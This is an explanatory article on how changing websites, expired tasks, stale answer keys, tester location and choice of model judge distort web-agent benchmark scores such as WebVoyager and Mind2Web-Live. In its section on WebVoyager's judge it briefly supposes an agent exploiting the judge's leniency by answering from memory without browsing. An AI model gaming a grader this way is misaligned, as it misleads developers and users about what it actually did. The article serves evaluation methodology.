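# How changing websites undermine reproducible tests of web agents

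## How a web-agent benchmark works and how site changes break it

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser to complete a task, such as finding a hotel or looking up a price. Researchers compare web agents using benchmarks, which are fixed lists of tasks, each with a rule for judging whether an attempt succeeded. The share of tasks judged successful is the success rate, which developers cite to rank their agents. Many benchmarks use real public websites, which the researchers don't control. These sites can change while the task list stays the same. Shops change their prices, airlines redesign their booking pages, and site owners add checks to block automated visitors.

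### One step, and then a grade

A web agent works in a loop. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent and a benchmark, both with that name, and the agent's loop is typical. At each step the agent receives a screenshot of the page with numbered boxes around the links, buttons and text fields. A language model that can read images writes a line of reasoning and then one action: click a numbered element, type into a text field, scroll, go back, or give a final answer. The browser carries out the action, the site responds, and a new screenshot starts the next step. The run ends when the agent answers or reaches 15 steps.

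A website can be described as a function, next page = E(current page, action). *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses websites hosted by its researchers, so they can make E deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. On the public internet, E can change whenever the site's owner changes the site.

Four kinds of grader are in common use. The simplest compares the agent's reply with a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues do this at three levels of strictness: the reply must match the reference exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning, as determined by a language model (so that "2h58min" matches "2 hour 58 minutes"). For tasks that change something on a site, they use a page-state check, a small program that inspects the site. If the task is to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program opens the newest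 post and checks that its address contains the right forum and its text contains the right words.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) grades agents against a recorded path. A person performs the task once while a tool saves every page and click, and the agent must then pick an acceptable element and the right operation at each step. A benchmark can also use a model judge, a language model that decides from screenshots, actions or answers whether the agent completed the task. The judge that He and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 85.3% of 300 tasks when given every screenshot, and on 75.3% when given only the last one.

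The choice of grader is tied to where the websites are hosted. Mind2Web is a snapshot benchmark, a test on saved copies of pages. Those copies never change, but they include only the pages someone saved, and Deng et al. concede that an agent fails at once if it takes a valid route outside the recording. WebVoyager is a live-web benchmark, a fixed list of tasks on real public websites. He et al. chose live sites deliberately because they wanted the pop-ups, floating ads and constant updates that real users meet. WebArena is a self-hosted sandbox. It runs a working shop, forum, code-hosting site and content manager on the researcher's own machines, with scripts that reset them to the same starting state. Its agents can explore freely, but only within a handful of sites. Page-state checks suit sandboxes best because they often need access to a site's database. Live-web benchmarks have to rely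 on reference answers and judges.

*WebForge* (2026) describes benchmark design as a trilemma between realism, reproducibility and scalability, and argues that no existing benchmark scores high on all three. The paper proposes its own solution, so it may overstate the weaknesses of the alternatives, but the tension between realism and reproducibility is real.

### The price of a PS4 protection plan

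He et al. illustrate their agent with the task of finding the price of a 2-year protection plan for a PS4 on Amazon. The agent opens Amazon, finds the console, reads the plan's price and returns $30.99.

In their illustration, $30.99 is only the agent's output. Suppose a benchmark's maintainer stores it as the correct answer, and Amazon later raises the price by two dollars. An agent that then finds the current price returns $32.99 and fails. Worse, an agent that skips the browsing and repeats the old price from its training data passes. The stored $30.99 has become a stale reference answer, one that the website no longer supports. No error message appears, so the results file shows the correct answer as an ordinary failure.

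He et al. anticipated that some of their benchmark's answers would go out of date. They labelled an answer "golden" if they could list the acceptable responses and expected them to stay correct in the short term, and "possible" otherwise. Only 22.3% of the answers were golden. The rest include answers that depend on prices and other live information, but also summaries and answers to questions with too many correct responses to list. For more than three quarters of the tasks, the stored answer is therefore an example of a good reply at the time, and a person or model has to judge whether an agent's answer is acceptable.

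### Five kinds of site drift

Repricing is one form of site drift, which is any change in a website's content, layout, functions or access rules after someone wrote a task for it. Different forms break different graders, and some are easier to notice than others.

| What changes | Example | Graders that break | Visible or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and prices | A shop reprices a plan | Reference answers, and model judges that rely on them | Silent |
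| Layout and workflow | A filter moves into a menu; a page element gets a new name | Recorded paths replayed on the live site; page-state checks tied to one address or element | Mostly silent: the check finds nothing and logs a failure |
| Removed functions | A site retires the search option a task depends on | All four, since no honest run can succeed | Visible to a person who tries the task, silent in the score |
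| Passed dates | A hotel stay in January 2024 | All four | Visible in the task's own wording |
| Access | CAPTCHAs, bot blocking, regional versions | All four | Visible in screenshots, but different by place and hour |

Site changes don't affect grading in a snapshot benchmark, because it uses saved pages. But as the live sites change, the saved pages resemble them less.

Han (2026) entered a contest built on WebRetriever, a live-web benchmark from July 2026, and reports the results in *WebFovea*. Among the benchmark's 100 public tasks, Han found 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity (global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100, for example). Because it includes these differences in definition, the count somewhat overstates how many answers went out of date, but the benchmark was only months old. Han's network also couldn't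 reach 16 sites, which may overlap with the 13 tasks. Han suggests storing a timestamped screenshot of the evidence with each reference answer so that later readers can tell whether an answer went out of date or was always wrong.

Layout changes also distort results in ways that no grader can detect. If a redesign adds three clicks to a task and the agent is limited to 15 steps, the task becomes harder even though its stored answer is still correct.

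Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence WebVoyager* that more than 75 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks contain fixed dates. WebVoyager's instructions, in a copy kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, tell users to update old dates by hand. But a calendar widget takes more clicks the further ahead the date is, so two teams that pick different dates run slightly different tests.

What an agent can access on a site depends on the tester's location as well as the time of the test. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN can show or hide whole sports on its homepage according to the visitor's location, and that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now intermittently present CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. A model judge may not count a blocked run as a failure. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) describes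 a run that a CAPTCHA stopped after the agent had correctly set the rental type, location and dates. The same paper reports that judges become too generous when they can read the agent's list of actions. Such a judge could plausibly pass a blocked run.

An expired task is one that nobody can complete as written any more, because the site has changed or a date has passed, so it needs to be replaced or removed. A task with a stale reference answer can still be completed and only needs a new answer, but the score alone doesn't distinguish it from an expired task.

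### A score has a date in it

A benchmark result can be written as S(A, T, G, d), the success rate of agent A on task list T, according to grader G, on date d. Here "agent" means the whole system, including the model and its harness (the code that connects the model to its tools). Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a score depends on both of these, as well as on the environment, the evaluator and the budget. On the live web, nobody can write down the full state of the environment, so the date and the tester's region together are the best available label for it.

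Now take an old agent's published score and a new agent's score from a year later, with the same tasks and grader. The difference splits into two parts:

S(new, later) − S(old, earlier) = [S(new, later) − S(old, later)] + [S(old, later) − S(old, earlier)]

Agent progress is the difference between the two agents' scores on the later date, and the effect of site changes is the difference between the old agent's scores on the two dates. Separating them requires running the old agent again on the later date, so a comparison that copies the old agent's score from the original paper can't tell them apart.

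In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the grading date can affect a score. Their grader checks an agent's claims against the pages the agent cited, as those pages stand at grading time. They saved one set of agent runs on 77 tasks and graded it again after a delay. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The agent's work was identical each time, and repeated grading of another fixed run changed its score by less than one point, so changes on the web probably caused nearly all of the fall.

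Huang and colleagues saw no systematic decline when they ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each run promptly. The problem is the gap between the date of the answer and the date of the evidence. That gap arose in their experiment when they graded old answers against newer evidence. With a stored answer key, the evidence is older than the answer, and the mismatch should grow in the same way.

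The grader also affects the score. When He and colleagues gave their agent's runs to three different model judges, the success rate was 55.1%, 57.1% or 63.0%, depending on the judge. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of an AI job interviewer, warns that a firm comparing raw scores over time can mistake the effect of a new reviewer for a decline in the agent. Web-agent benchmarks run the same risk whenever someone upgrades the judge.

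### Sixty out of a hundred

An invented example shows how expired tasks distort scores. An agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, for a success rate of 60%. A year later, 22 of the tasks have expired. An equally able agent solves 60% of the remaining 78, or 46.8 tasks on average. Its score is 46.8% if the expired tasks count as failures and 60% if they are excluded.

So the full list shows a drop of 13.2 points between two equally able agents. Scoring on the full list can also hide progress. A better agent that solves 75% of the working tasks gets 58.5% on the full list and appears slightly worse than its predecessor. To match the old 60%, it would have to solve about 77% of the working tasks.

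Dropping the expired tasks works in this example because it assumes they were exactly as hard as the rest. Real expired tasks may not be. The WebVoyager instructions place most time-sensitive tasks on Booking and Google Flights, where calendars make tasks harder. The WebVoyager paper also reports results for a text-only agent, which solved 2.3% of the Booking tasks and 7.1% of the Google Flights tasks, against 40.1% overall. The per-site figures imply that removing both sites would raise the text-only agent's score to about 46%, but would raise the score of the agent with screenshots only from 59.1% to about 60%. The gap between them would shrink from 19 points to 15 without any change to either agent.

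The other danger is that whoever decides which tasks are impossible often wants a high score. In the invented example, suppose the team removes the 22 expired tasks plus 10 more that still work but that its agent always fails. The agent still solves 46.8 tasks, now out of 68, so its success rate is 68.8%, nearly nine points higher than if the team had removed only the expired tasks. Akkil and colleagues report that one real team excluded 55 WebVoyager tasks as "impossible" when many were only difficult.

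### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

People use "reproducible" for at least three different things, and each needs a different amount of control.

Repeating a run means giving the same agent the same tasks again soon afterwards to measure how much the score varies between identical runs. The sites only need to stay the same for a few hours. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), seven runs of one unchanged financial research agent passed between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria, a spread of twelve percentage points. According to the WebVoyager instructions, setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) to zero does not eliminate this variation. Comparing one run before a redesign with one run after it therefore gives very little evidence about the redesign's effect.

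Reproducing a published score is far more demanding. To get the same number, perhaps a year later, another team needs the original task list with every edited date, the same grader, the same region, the same policy on CAPTCHAs and the same websites. Good record-keeping supplies most of that. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which introduces the KNOWS benchmark, promises manual checks of the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks with website-derived answers that its graders rely on. It also promises to log every change as a new version and archive the old ones, and says this keeps earlier results reproducible. That seems too strong for any task that depends on a live page, because an archive can restore T and G but not d. *TimeWarp* (2026) describes the reproducibility of live-web results as "inherently constrained" by content updates that nobody running the test can control. Only saved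 pages or a resettable sandbox can restore the old websites.

A fair comparison of two agents doesn't require frozen websites, but it does require testing both agents in the same week, from the same region, on the same tasks and with the same grader, with enough repeated runs to account for random variation. Huang and colleagues found that their three agents kept the same order by average score across the 30-day gap, even though 12.6% of the pairwise orderings on individual tasks changed. Zhu and colleagues add that testers must decide whether they are comparing models or finished products. Two models need the same harness. Finished products can each use their own, but then the winner's margin may not be due to its model.

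Expired tasks still distort a side-by-side test, though less severely. In the invented example, agents that solve 75% and 60% of the working tasks score 58.5% and 46.8% on the full list. The better agent still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to 11.7.

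## Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live, where task expiry was first counted

Mind2Web's task list came out in 2023. About a year later, a team from the company iMean AI retried 780 of the tasks on the live websites and found that 96 of them, or 12%, could no longer be done. The true expiry rate is probably higher, because the team had already excluded the tasks most likely to fail.

### Recording 2,350 tasks

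To test whether agents could handle websites they had never seen, Deng and colleagues chose 137 sites popular in the United States, across 31 subject areas. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to invent realistic tasks and perform them. They checked 2,411 recordings and kept 2,350.

The recording tool split every action into two steps. The worker first selected an element (a link, button or text field) by clicking it, and the tool blocked the click. The worker then chose an operation, such as clicking or typing, and the tool carried it out. The tool also saved each page's code and layout, along with the network traffic. The average task took 7.3 actions, on pages with more than 1,100 elements.

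Workers closed pop-ups and cleared CAPTCHAs before recording, and the researchers avoided sites that caused problems for their tool. So the saved pages were tidier than the live web even on the day they were recorded.

At each step, the agent gets a list of the human's earlier actions, and a task counts as a success only if every step is right. The model with the best step score in the original paper got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar sites, but 5.2% of whole tasks.

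### Valid steps that count as errors

Saved pages don't change, so a search for a flight in spring 2023 still works on the calendar Mind2Web saved at the time. *Region4Web* (2026), which studies how agents read pages, used the snapshots because it needed real pages with a known correct element at each step. But a high score on Mind2Web today only shows that an agent can operate websites as they were in 2023.

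The single recorded path is a more serious problem. Suppose the worker filtered a list of films by genre and then sorted it by popularity. An agent that sorts first fails that step, and so the whole task, although both orders give the same list. If an agent always chooses a valid action but has a 10% chance of differing from the worker at each step, its chance of matching all seven steps of a task is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so it would fail more than half of such tasks without making a mistake.

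Deng and colleagues relaxed the rule for elements that do the same thing, so clicking either a button or the text inside it counts. The change doesn't account for different routes through a site, and it misses some equivalent elements. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes an agent that lost points for choosing functionally identical elements nested deeper in the page's code. It also lost points for clicking a text field before typing in it, because Mind2Web's recordings go straight to the typing.

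*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) showed how much these rules can lower an agent's score. The researchers tested SeeAct, an agent that used a version of GPT-4 able to read screenshots, on 90 Mind2Web tasks on live websites, with a person watching to judge success. SeeAct completed 3 of the 90 tasks by the offline rules and 34 on the live sites. To keep the live test fair, the researchers updated old dates and replaced tasks that site changes had broken with others from the same test sets. This kept the list at 90 tasks, but the researchers did not count how many had expired.

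### 96 of 780

Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) made the count for *WebCanvas*, a system for testing agents on live sites. They took 601 random tasks from Mind2Web's training set and all 179 from one part of its test set, and tried to annotate each one again on the real website. They dropped 96 tasks that had expired and 142 that were ambiguous or had no clear set of steps that would prove success. The remaining 542 tasks, 51 of them reworded, became Mind2Web-Live, with 438 for training and 104 for testing.

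Before sampling, Pan and colleagues excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time, so the 12% figure leaves out the tasks most likely to break. Nearly all the excluded booking tasks would have expired within the year as their dates passed. Travel is one of Mind2Web's five main categories, so the exclusion probably removed many travel tasks.

The 142 discarded tasks also make the figure less certain. Some of them may have expired, but the count includes them all as unexpired. Without them, the expired share is 96 of 638, or 15%.

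The "year" is counted from Mind2Web's publication in June 2023 to the new annotations, and the files in iMeanAI's *Mind2Web-Live* are dated 28 May 2024. Workers had recorded the tasks before publication, so the tasks were somewhat more than a year old when the team found them broken. This makes expiry look slightly faster than it was, but excluding every dated task has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

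The count also covers only tasks that had become impossible. Tasks that an agent could still complete stayed in the set, even if their recorded path had changed. *WebForge* cites the 12% alongside a later figure of 47%, but the two can't be read as a trend because the 47%, from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), includes tasks with outdated paths as well as invalid tasks.

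### Checking milestones

Pan and colleagues returned to live sites, so they needed a grader that could handle both alternative routes and redesigns. They introduced the key node, a step that every successful route must include. One of their example tasks is to find top-rated upcoming adventure movies on Rotten Tomatoes. An agent can start at the site's homepage or come in from a search engine, and it can filter by genre before or after sorting by popularity. The task has three key nodes: reaching the page of upcoming movies, applying the genre filter and sorting the list.

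Each key node has an automatic check of the page's URL, an element's position in the page's code, or the text in an element. Depending on the task, the check requires an exact match, a partial match, or the same meaning as judged by a language model. An agent succeeds at a task if it passes all the task's key nodes, of which there are 4.5 on average. A separate score, the completion rate, is the share of key nodes passed.

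Annotators based the check on the page's address whenever the address reflected the step. In a task about finding parking with free Wi-Fi on Yelp, the check looks for "WiFi.free" in the address. Yelp can move its Wi-Fi filter to another menu without breaking this check, as long as the address still contains "WiFi.free".

The task of adding all of a game's extra content to the cart on Steam needs a different kind of check, which identifies one button by its exact position in the page's code. If a designer wraps that button in one more layer of code, the check breaks, even though a shopper would notice no change.

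Key nodes also avoid the problem of stale reference answers. The check for the Rotten Tomatoes task doesn't contain any film titles, so it still works when next month's releases replace this month's, but it doesn't test whether the agent would name the right film. WebCanvas added support for checking final answers in August 2024, and reference answers can again go stale in any task that uses it.

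Pan and colleagues found that reaching the last key node was enough to prove success in only 46 of the 104 test tasks. In the others, an agent could reach that node having skipped something the user asked for, so the grader can't simply check where the agent ends up.

The method depends on annotators knowing every sensible route. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may miss some, in which case a step marked as necessary isn't, and a correct run fails. Xue and colleagues object that key nodes are still prone to website changes. That seems right, because URL checks remove much of the dependence on page layout but add a dependence on how each site writes its addresses, which can also change.

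### Three months of repairs

Someone therefore has to keep verifying that the checks still work, and WebCanvas automates part of that job. When a person first performs a task, the recording tool stores each action along with the element's position in the code, its content and its coordinates on the screen. Software can later replay the whole run on the live site, using these details to find each element. If an element has disappeared or a key node no longer registers, the software sends an alert with an error report, and a person repairs or deletes the task. Each repair took about half as much human work as the original annotation.

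A failed replay shows only that one recorded route no longer works, so a person has to look for another before counting the task as expired. Over three months, Pan and colleagues found that 7 of the 542 tasks had expired and that the recorded path had changed for 11 more. They deleted the 7 expired tasks and annotated the other 11 again.

Converting these counts to yearly rates requires an assumption, that the same fraction of the surviving tasks breaks in every quarter. If q is the share lost in three months, the share lost in a year is

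1 − (1 − q)⁴

If we count only expired tasks, q is 7/542, or 1.3%, which gives about 5% a year. If we also count tasks whose path changed, q is 18/542, or 3.3%, which gives about 13% a year. A changed path may leave the key nodes intact, so the share of tasks that would be graded wrongly after a year without repairs probably lies between 5% and 13%.

Seven tasks are too few to estimate the yearly expiry rate precisely. If tasks expire independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 10%. The real uncertainty is larger, because one redesign can break every task on a site at once.

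The 5% rate is well below the 12% that the same team found over the first year, probably because of selection. The 542 tasks contained no dates, had clear instructions and had already survived a year of site changes, so the most fragile ones were gone before the three months began. It would be a mistake to apply the lower rate, which comes from a recently cleaned list, to a raw one.

Maintenance also changes what a score measures. Once the team deletes seven tasks and adjusts others, an agent tested in September faces a slightly different set of tasks from one tested in June. The difference is small here, but it grows with every round of repairs unless the maintainers keep and label the old versions.

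### The offline favourite falls behind

Pan and colleagues also compared saved pages with live sites by running three agents on both versions of 40 tasks from the Mind2Web-Live test set. One was MindAct, which Deng and colleagues had built by training language models on about 1,000 of Mind2Web's human recordings. The other two used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no such training.

On the saved pages, MindAct got 44.3% of steps right, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4 and 15.5% for GPT-3.5. On the live sites, MindAct came last, passing 25.5% of key nodes, compared with 41.1% for GPT-4 and 35.4% for GPT-3.5.

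The table gives the results for whole tasks as counts, calculated from the published percentages, because counts are easier to judge. It includes the earlier test by Zheng and colleagues, whose fine-tuned FLAN-T5 model followed MindAct's method.

| Test | Agent | Tasks fully correct on saved pages | Tasks completed on live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 90 tasks | Fine-tuned FLAN-T5 | 4 | 8 |
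| | GPT-4 | 1 | 12 |
| Pan and colleagues, 40 tasks | MindAct | 4 | 3 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 4 |
| | GPT-4 | 2 | 4 |

In the 40-task test, MindAct trailed both GPT models on the live web by a single task, which is too small a gap to rank the agents. The gaps in the step and key-node scores are much wider, but those two scores measure different things. The offline step score gives credit for predicting the worker's next action, with the worker's own history supplied each time, while the live key-node score gives credit for reaching milestones. In the live test, an agent that takes a wrong turn also has to continue from where that leaves it.

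Site drift may well have contributed to the reversal, since MindAct had learned from pages that were a year old, as Pan and colleagues point out. But the grader changed at the same time as the websites, and that change alone could explain the reversal. MindAct had learned how Mind2Web's workers tended to do tasks, and the offline test scores agents on how closely they match those workers. GPT-4 took different routes and lost points for them offline even when they worked.

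The earlier test supports this second explanation. Zheng and colleagues saw the same reversal by January 2024, seven months after Mind2Web came out, even though they had replaced the tasks that site changes had broken. Drift could still have contributed, since the remaining pages may have looked different from those in the training data. To separate the two causes, someone would have needed to run MindAct on the live sites in 2023, when its training data was fresh.

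### A British address

Pan and colleagues also found that an agent's score depended heavily on the country it browsed from. They ran the same GPT-3.5 agent on the 104 test tasks, varying the country, operating system and browser.

| Location | System and browser | Success rate | Key nodes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Windows, Chrome | 16.5% | 40.2% |
| United States | Windows, Firefox | 20.2% | 42.1% |
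| United States | Linux, Chrome | 15.4% | 36.5% |
| United Kingdom | Windows, Chrome | 8.65% | 23.6% |
| Singapore | Windows, Chrome | 21.2% | 42.3% |

With a British internet address, the agent completed 9 tasks instead of about 17. It also needed more than twice as many steps for each key node it reached. Three runs of the standard American set-up had a standard deviation of 2 points, so a drop of nearly 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller differences in the table, such as the one between Chrome and Firefox, could be due to chance.

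Pan and colleagues don't identify the cause. Distance from the United States can't fully explain it, since the agent did at least as well from Singapore. Some American shops may send British visitors to a separate site or block them, and British visitors often have to get past a cookie notice first. The grader may also have lowered the score. If a site redirects the agent to a British version with a different address, a URL check written for the American version can fail even when the agent completes the task correctly.

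If 12% of the tasks expired and the agent did equally well on the rest, its success rate would fall from 16.5% to about 14.5%. Testing from a different country lowered the rate by roughly four times as much. That drop was also larger than the 6.6-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the best model in the main results, so a team testing from Britain could have blamed its model for a low score caused by its location. Pan and colleagues recommend a Windows machine with Chrome or Firefox, preferably on a server in the United States. This makes scores easier to compare but doesn't show how well an agent would work for users elsewhere.

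Results varied even with the recommended set-up. The paper reports that one version of GPT-4o succeeded on 22.1% of the 104 test tasks. The project's documentation from autumn 2024, WebCanvas (2024), gives 28.8% for the same version on the same test set, a difference of seven tasks. In between, the team had updated its software and the websites had had a few months to change. Some of the gap may also be luck, and the two published figures aren't enough to separate these possible causes.

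Access rules changed too. According to the later documentation, in the copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, Google had begun to block searches by agents that operate a browser, so users had to search through Google's API instead. The software also has a mode in which a person can clear obstacles such as bot checks. This lets developers see what an agent can do once those obstacles are removed, but the resulting score isn't comparable with one from an unattended run.

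### Last updated in October 2024

The models in these tests are several generations old, so the best success rate in the 2024 paper, GPT-4's 23.1%, doesn't indicate what agents can do now. The expiry counts and the region test are still useful because they are mostly about the websites and the graders.

Mind2Web-Live appears to be abandoned. In December 2024 the project announced a new software version and promised an up-to-date leaderboard. The Ecosyste.ms record, which runs to April 2025, lists the last code change on 5 February 2025. As of August 2026, the tasks on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face had last been updated by iMeanAI on 31 October 2024. The company may have made repairs on its own platform, but a researcher who downloads the public files gets tasks last updated nearly two years earlier.

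At the yearly rates from the three-month follow-up, about a tenth of those tasks would have expired by now, and about a quarter would have expired or changed path. These are rough extrapolations from 18 tasks, and a few big redesigns could make them far too low. In 2025, Xue and colleagues added 34 of the tasks to their own benchmark and became responsible for maintaining them there.

The pages that the 2024 annotators saw are harder to recover than those from 2023, whose snapshots still open exactly as the workers left them. The project's documentation lists raw page code among its downloads, but *Region4Web* reports that the raw data identifies pages only by their addresses and includes no snapshots. Those addresses now lead to pages with different content and layouts, so a researcher who suspects that a key node was wrong from the start can't check it against the original page.

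## WebVoyager and its many edited versions

Many companies that build web agents report a WebVoyager score, but the benchmark's creators have not actively maintained it, according to Akkil and colleagues. Each company repairs or removes tasks itself, whereas Mind2Web-Live had one team repairing its tasks, at least until late 2024. Between November 2024 and January 2025, five companies published WebVoyager scores of 82% to 89% after removing 3, 8, 35, 41 and 55 tasks from the same original list.

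### Writing 643 tasks

He and colleagues picked 15 popular websites, including Amazon, Booking, ESPN, GitHub, Google Flights and the recipe site Allrecipes. They left out sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA. For five of the sites they rewrote some Mind2Web tasks, then showed samples to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote about 100 more. The researchers checked these by hand and added them to the pool. They repeated the process with the larger pool until each site had at least 40 tasks, and checked that the tasks rarely overlapped and that the sites contained the answers.

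Those checks applied to the websites as they were at the time. *Training & evaluating browser agents*, a post by Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents, quotes a WebVoyager task about a hotel in Chennai for the night of 20 December 2023. The task had already expired when the WebVoyager paper came out in January 2024.

He and colleagues accepted such problems because they wanted to test agents on what users actually need, which often includes live information such as today's flight prices. They also tested a version of ChatGPT that relied on Bing. It couldn't open some of the sites directly or use their sorting tools, and it completed 30.8% of the tasks, against 59.1% for their own agent. This is good evidence that an agent has to operate the website itself rather than read pages through a search engine, but not that the website has to be live, since an agent could also operate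 a working copy.

Because WebVoyager uses live sites, its reference answers can go out of date. The paper labels 22.3% of them "golden", meaning they were expected to stay correct in the short term. It labels the rest "possible" and confirms them only for the period of its own experiments.

A later user therefore can't tell from the labels which answers have gone stale. The "possible" label applies both to a summary of a page that never changes and to a flight price that changes hourly. A "golden" answer may also be out of date by now, because that label only covered the short term.

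### A judge without an answer key

People graded the main results, but He and colleagues also wanted a cheaper method that other teams could use. They chose GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, as a judge. It receives the task, the agent's final answer and screenshots from the run, then writes out its reasoning and returns success or failure. Under its instructions, it must fail a run that completes only part of the task, and rely on the screenshots when they contradict the agent's answer.

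The judge doesn't receive the reference answer. If Amazon raises the price of a protection plan, an agent that reports the new price can still pass, because the screenshot shows the same price. The judge is therefore much less vulnerable to outdated reference answers than a grader that compares text. This doesn't help with tasks whose dates have passed or that depend on a function the site has removed.

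The judge is also instructed to accept any part of the agent's answer that the screenshots don't show. An agent could exploit this by answering from its training data without finding the information on the site.

The judge agreed with people more often when it saw every screenshot instead of only the last one. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.51 to 0.70. The human annotators' kappa with one another was about 0.7 before they discussed their differences. The success rate the judge gave the same runs also rose, from 47.7% to 58.3%.

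Later teams gave the judge different numbers of screenshots. According to a comparison by Akkil and colleagues, the team behind the agent Wilbur used one, Runner H's team used five, and the company Convergence used 15 and then had people check every result. The screenshots alone could account for a difference of several points between two of these agents.

The choice of judge model also affects the score. WebVoyager tested agents built on GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and had each model judge all three agents. Each model gave its highest score to the agent built on itself. Claude 3 Opus, for example, gave its own agent 61.6%, while GPT-4V gave the same agent 52.8%. A company that uses the same model as both agent and judge may therefore get an inflated score.

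### The Emergence AI audit

Akkil and colleagues published their audit in March 2026. Two annotators independently reviewed all 643 tasks, and the team examined how earlier studies had run them. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which sells agents and built Agent-E, one of the agents in the comparison. The company benefits if its rivals' higher scores look unreliable. But several of those rivals published accounts of what they changed, which largely support the audit.

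At least 75 tasks contain fixed dates, which teams updated in different ways. Agent-E added eight months to each date, while the company Browser Use added one year. Many other teams gave no details, so nobody can reconstruct the tasks their agents received.

Other tasks depend on the time of day. One asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now" but not open 24 hours. There may be several in the middle of a working day and none at three in the morning, so an agent could fail because of when its developers started the test.

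About 15% of the tasks, or roughly 96, need little or no browsing. They ask for facts such as the men's 100-metre world record or the release date of a *Guardians of the Galaxy* film, which a model may remember from training or find with one search. Xue and colleagues found that an agent limited to searching solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks. Many of these easy tasks still work after sites change, so their share of the list grows as teams delete expired tasks.

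The tasks don't require agents to stay on the intended website either. An agent that can't find a vegetarian lasagna recipe on Allrecipes may look for one elsewhere. He and colleagues gave their agent an action for jumping to Google and told it to look for other sources when a CAPTCHA blocked it. So an agent could still complete some tasks after the intended site had blocked it.

Later teams handled blocking differently. The Wilbur and Agent-E papers counted a CAPTCHA or a server outage as a failure, while most of the others didn't report what they did. Only three of the 11 results in the comparison were reported with the country where the agent ran. Two were for Agent-E, in India, and one was for Runner H, in the United States. Pan and colleagues had seen a success rate fall by almost half when they moved an agent from an American address to a British one, so leaving out the location could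 matter more than the differences between the leading agents.

### The same benchmark with 588, 608 or 640 tasks

The table below combines the audit's comparison with data from two other sources. The leaderboard site Steel.dev supplies the publication months for most of the agents and the task count for the company Kura. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives the number of tasks removed for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent; Akkil and colleagues list that number as unknown. The last column shows what each agent's score would be if every removed task counted as a failure.

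| Agent | Published | Tasks tested | Reported success rate | Rate on all 643 if removed tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own agent | January 2024 | 643 | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Agent-E with automatic self-checking | 2024 | 643 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Kura | November 2024 | 602 | 87% | 81.5% |
| Browser Use | December 2024 | 588 | 89% | 81.3% |
| Project Mariner (Google) | December 2024 | Unknown | 83.5% | Unknown |
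| Convergence | January 2025 | 640 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | January 2025 | 635 | 85.85% | 84.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025 | 608 | 87% | 82.3% |

Browser Use reported 89% on 588 tasks, which is about 523 successes. Out of the full 643 tasks, 523 successes would be about 81%. If the agent would instead have solved all 55 of the removed tasks, its rate would be about 90%. (The company's own post gives 89.1% on 586 tasks, which also works out at 81% of the full list.)

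A fair score would lie somewhere between these bounds. Some of the 55 tasks were probably impossible and should not count against the agent, but Akkil and colleagues judged that many were only difficult. Browser Use has the highest reported score in the table, but at the lower bound it is level with Agent-E, whose developers removed no tasks, and Skyvern moves into first place.

The lists probably differ mostly because people disagreed about what counts as broken, or put different amounts of effort into repairing a task before deleting it. Some may also have tested from places where certain sites worked differently. Site drift can't explain such a large difference, because the five companies that reported how many tasks they removed published within about three months of each other, too short a time for the number of broken tasks to range from 3 to 55.

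A fair ranking would score every agent on only the tasks that all the teams kept, which requires results for each task. Skyvern published all its runs, and Browser Use published a list of the tasks it removed. OpenAI gave only the number of tasks it removed, 35, and warned that results based on different sets of removed tasks may not be directly comparable. Google removed an unknown number of "obsolete" tasks for Project Mariner. It may be too late to retest that agent, since Android Authority (2026) reported in May that Google was shutting it down.

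The WebVoyager paper also limited its agent to 15 steps, while OpenAI allowed up to 200. Browser Use's agent took 36 steps on average for a Google Flights task. Some of the rise from 59% in early 2024 to nearly 90% a year later therefore comes from longer runs, so the two results are hard to compare even on tasks that never changed.

### Checking only the failures

Browser Use changed the grading as well. Zunic explains in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* that the company didn't trust WebVoyager's model judge and let it return "unknown" for uncertain cases. People then reviewed the runs marked "unknown" or "failed" and corrected the mistakes, but they didn't review the runs marked as successes. Akkil and colleagues object that this favours higher scores.

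Suppose, for example, that an agent actually completes 60 of 100 tasks, and the judge is wrong about 15% of the successes and 15% of the failures, roughly the error rate that He and colleagues measured. The judge passes 51 of the 60 good runs and 6 of the 40 bad ones, for a score of 57%. People then review the 43 runs that the judge failed, find the 9 good ones, and raise the score to 66%. This correction turns a score that was three points too low into one that is six points too high. Reviewing a random sample of both the passed and the failed runs would have avoided this.

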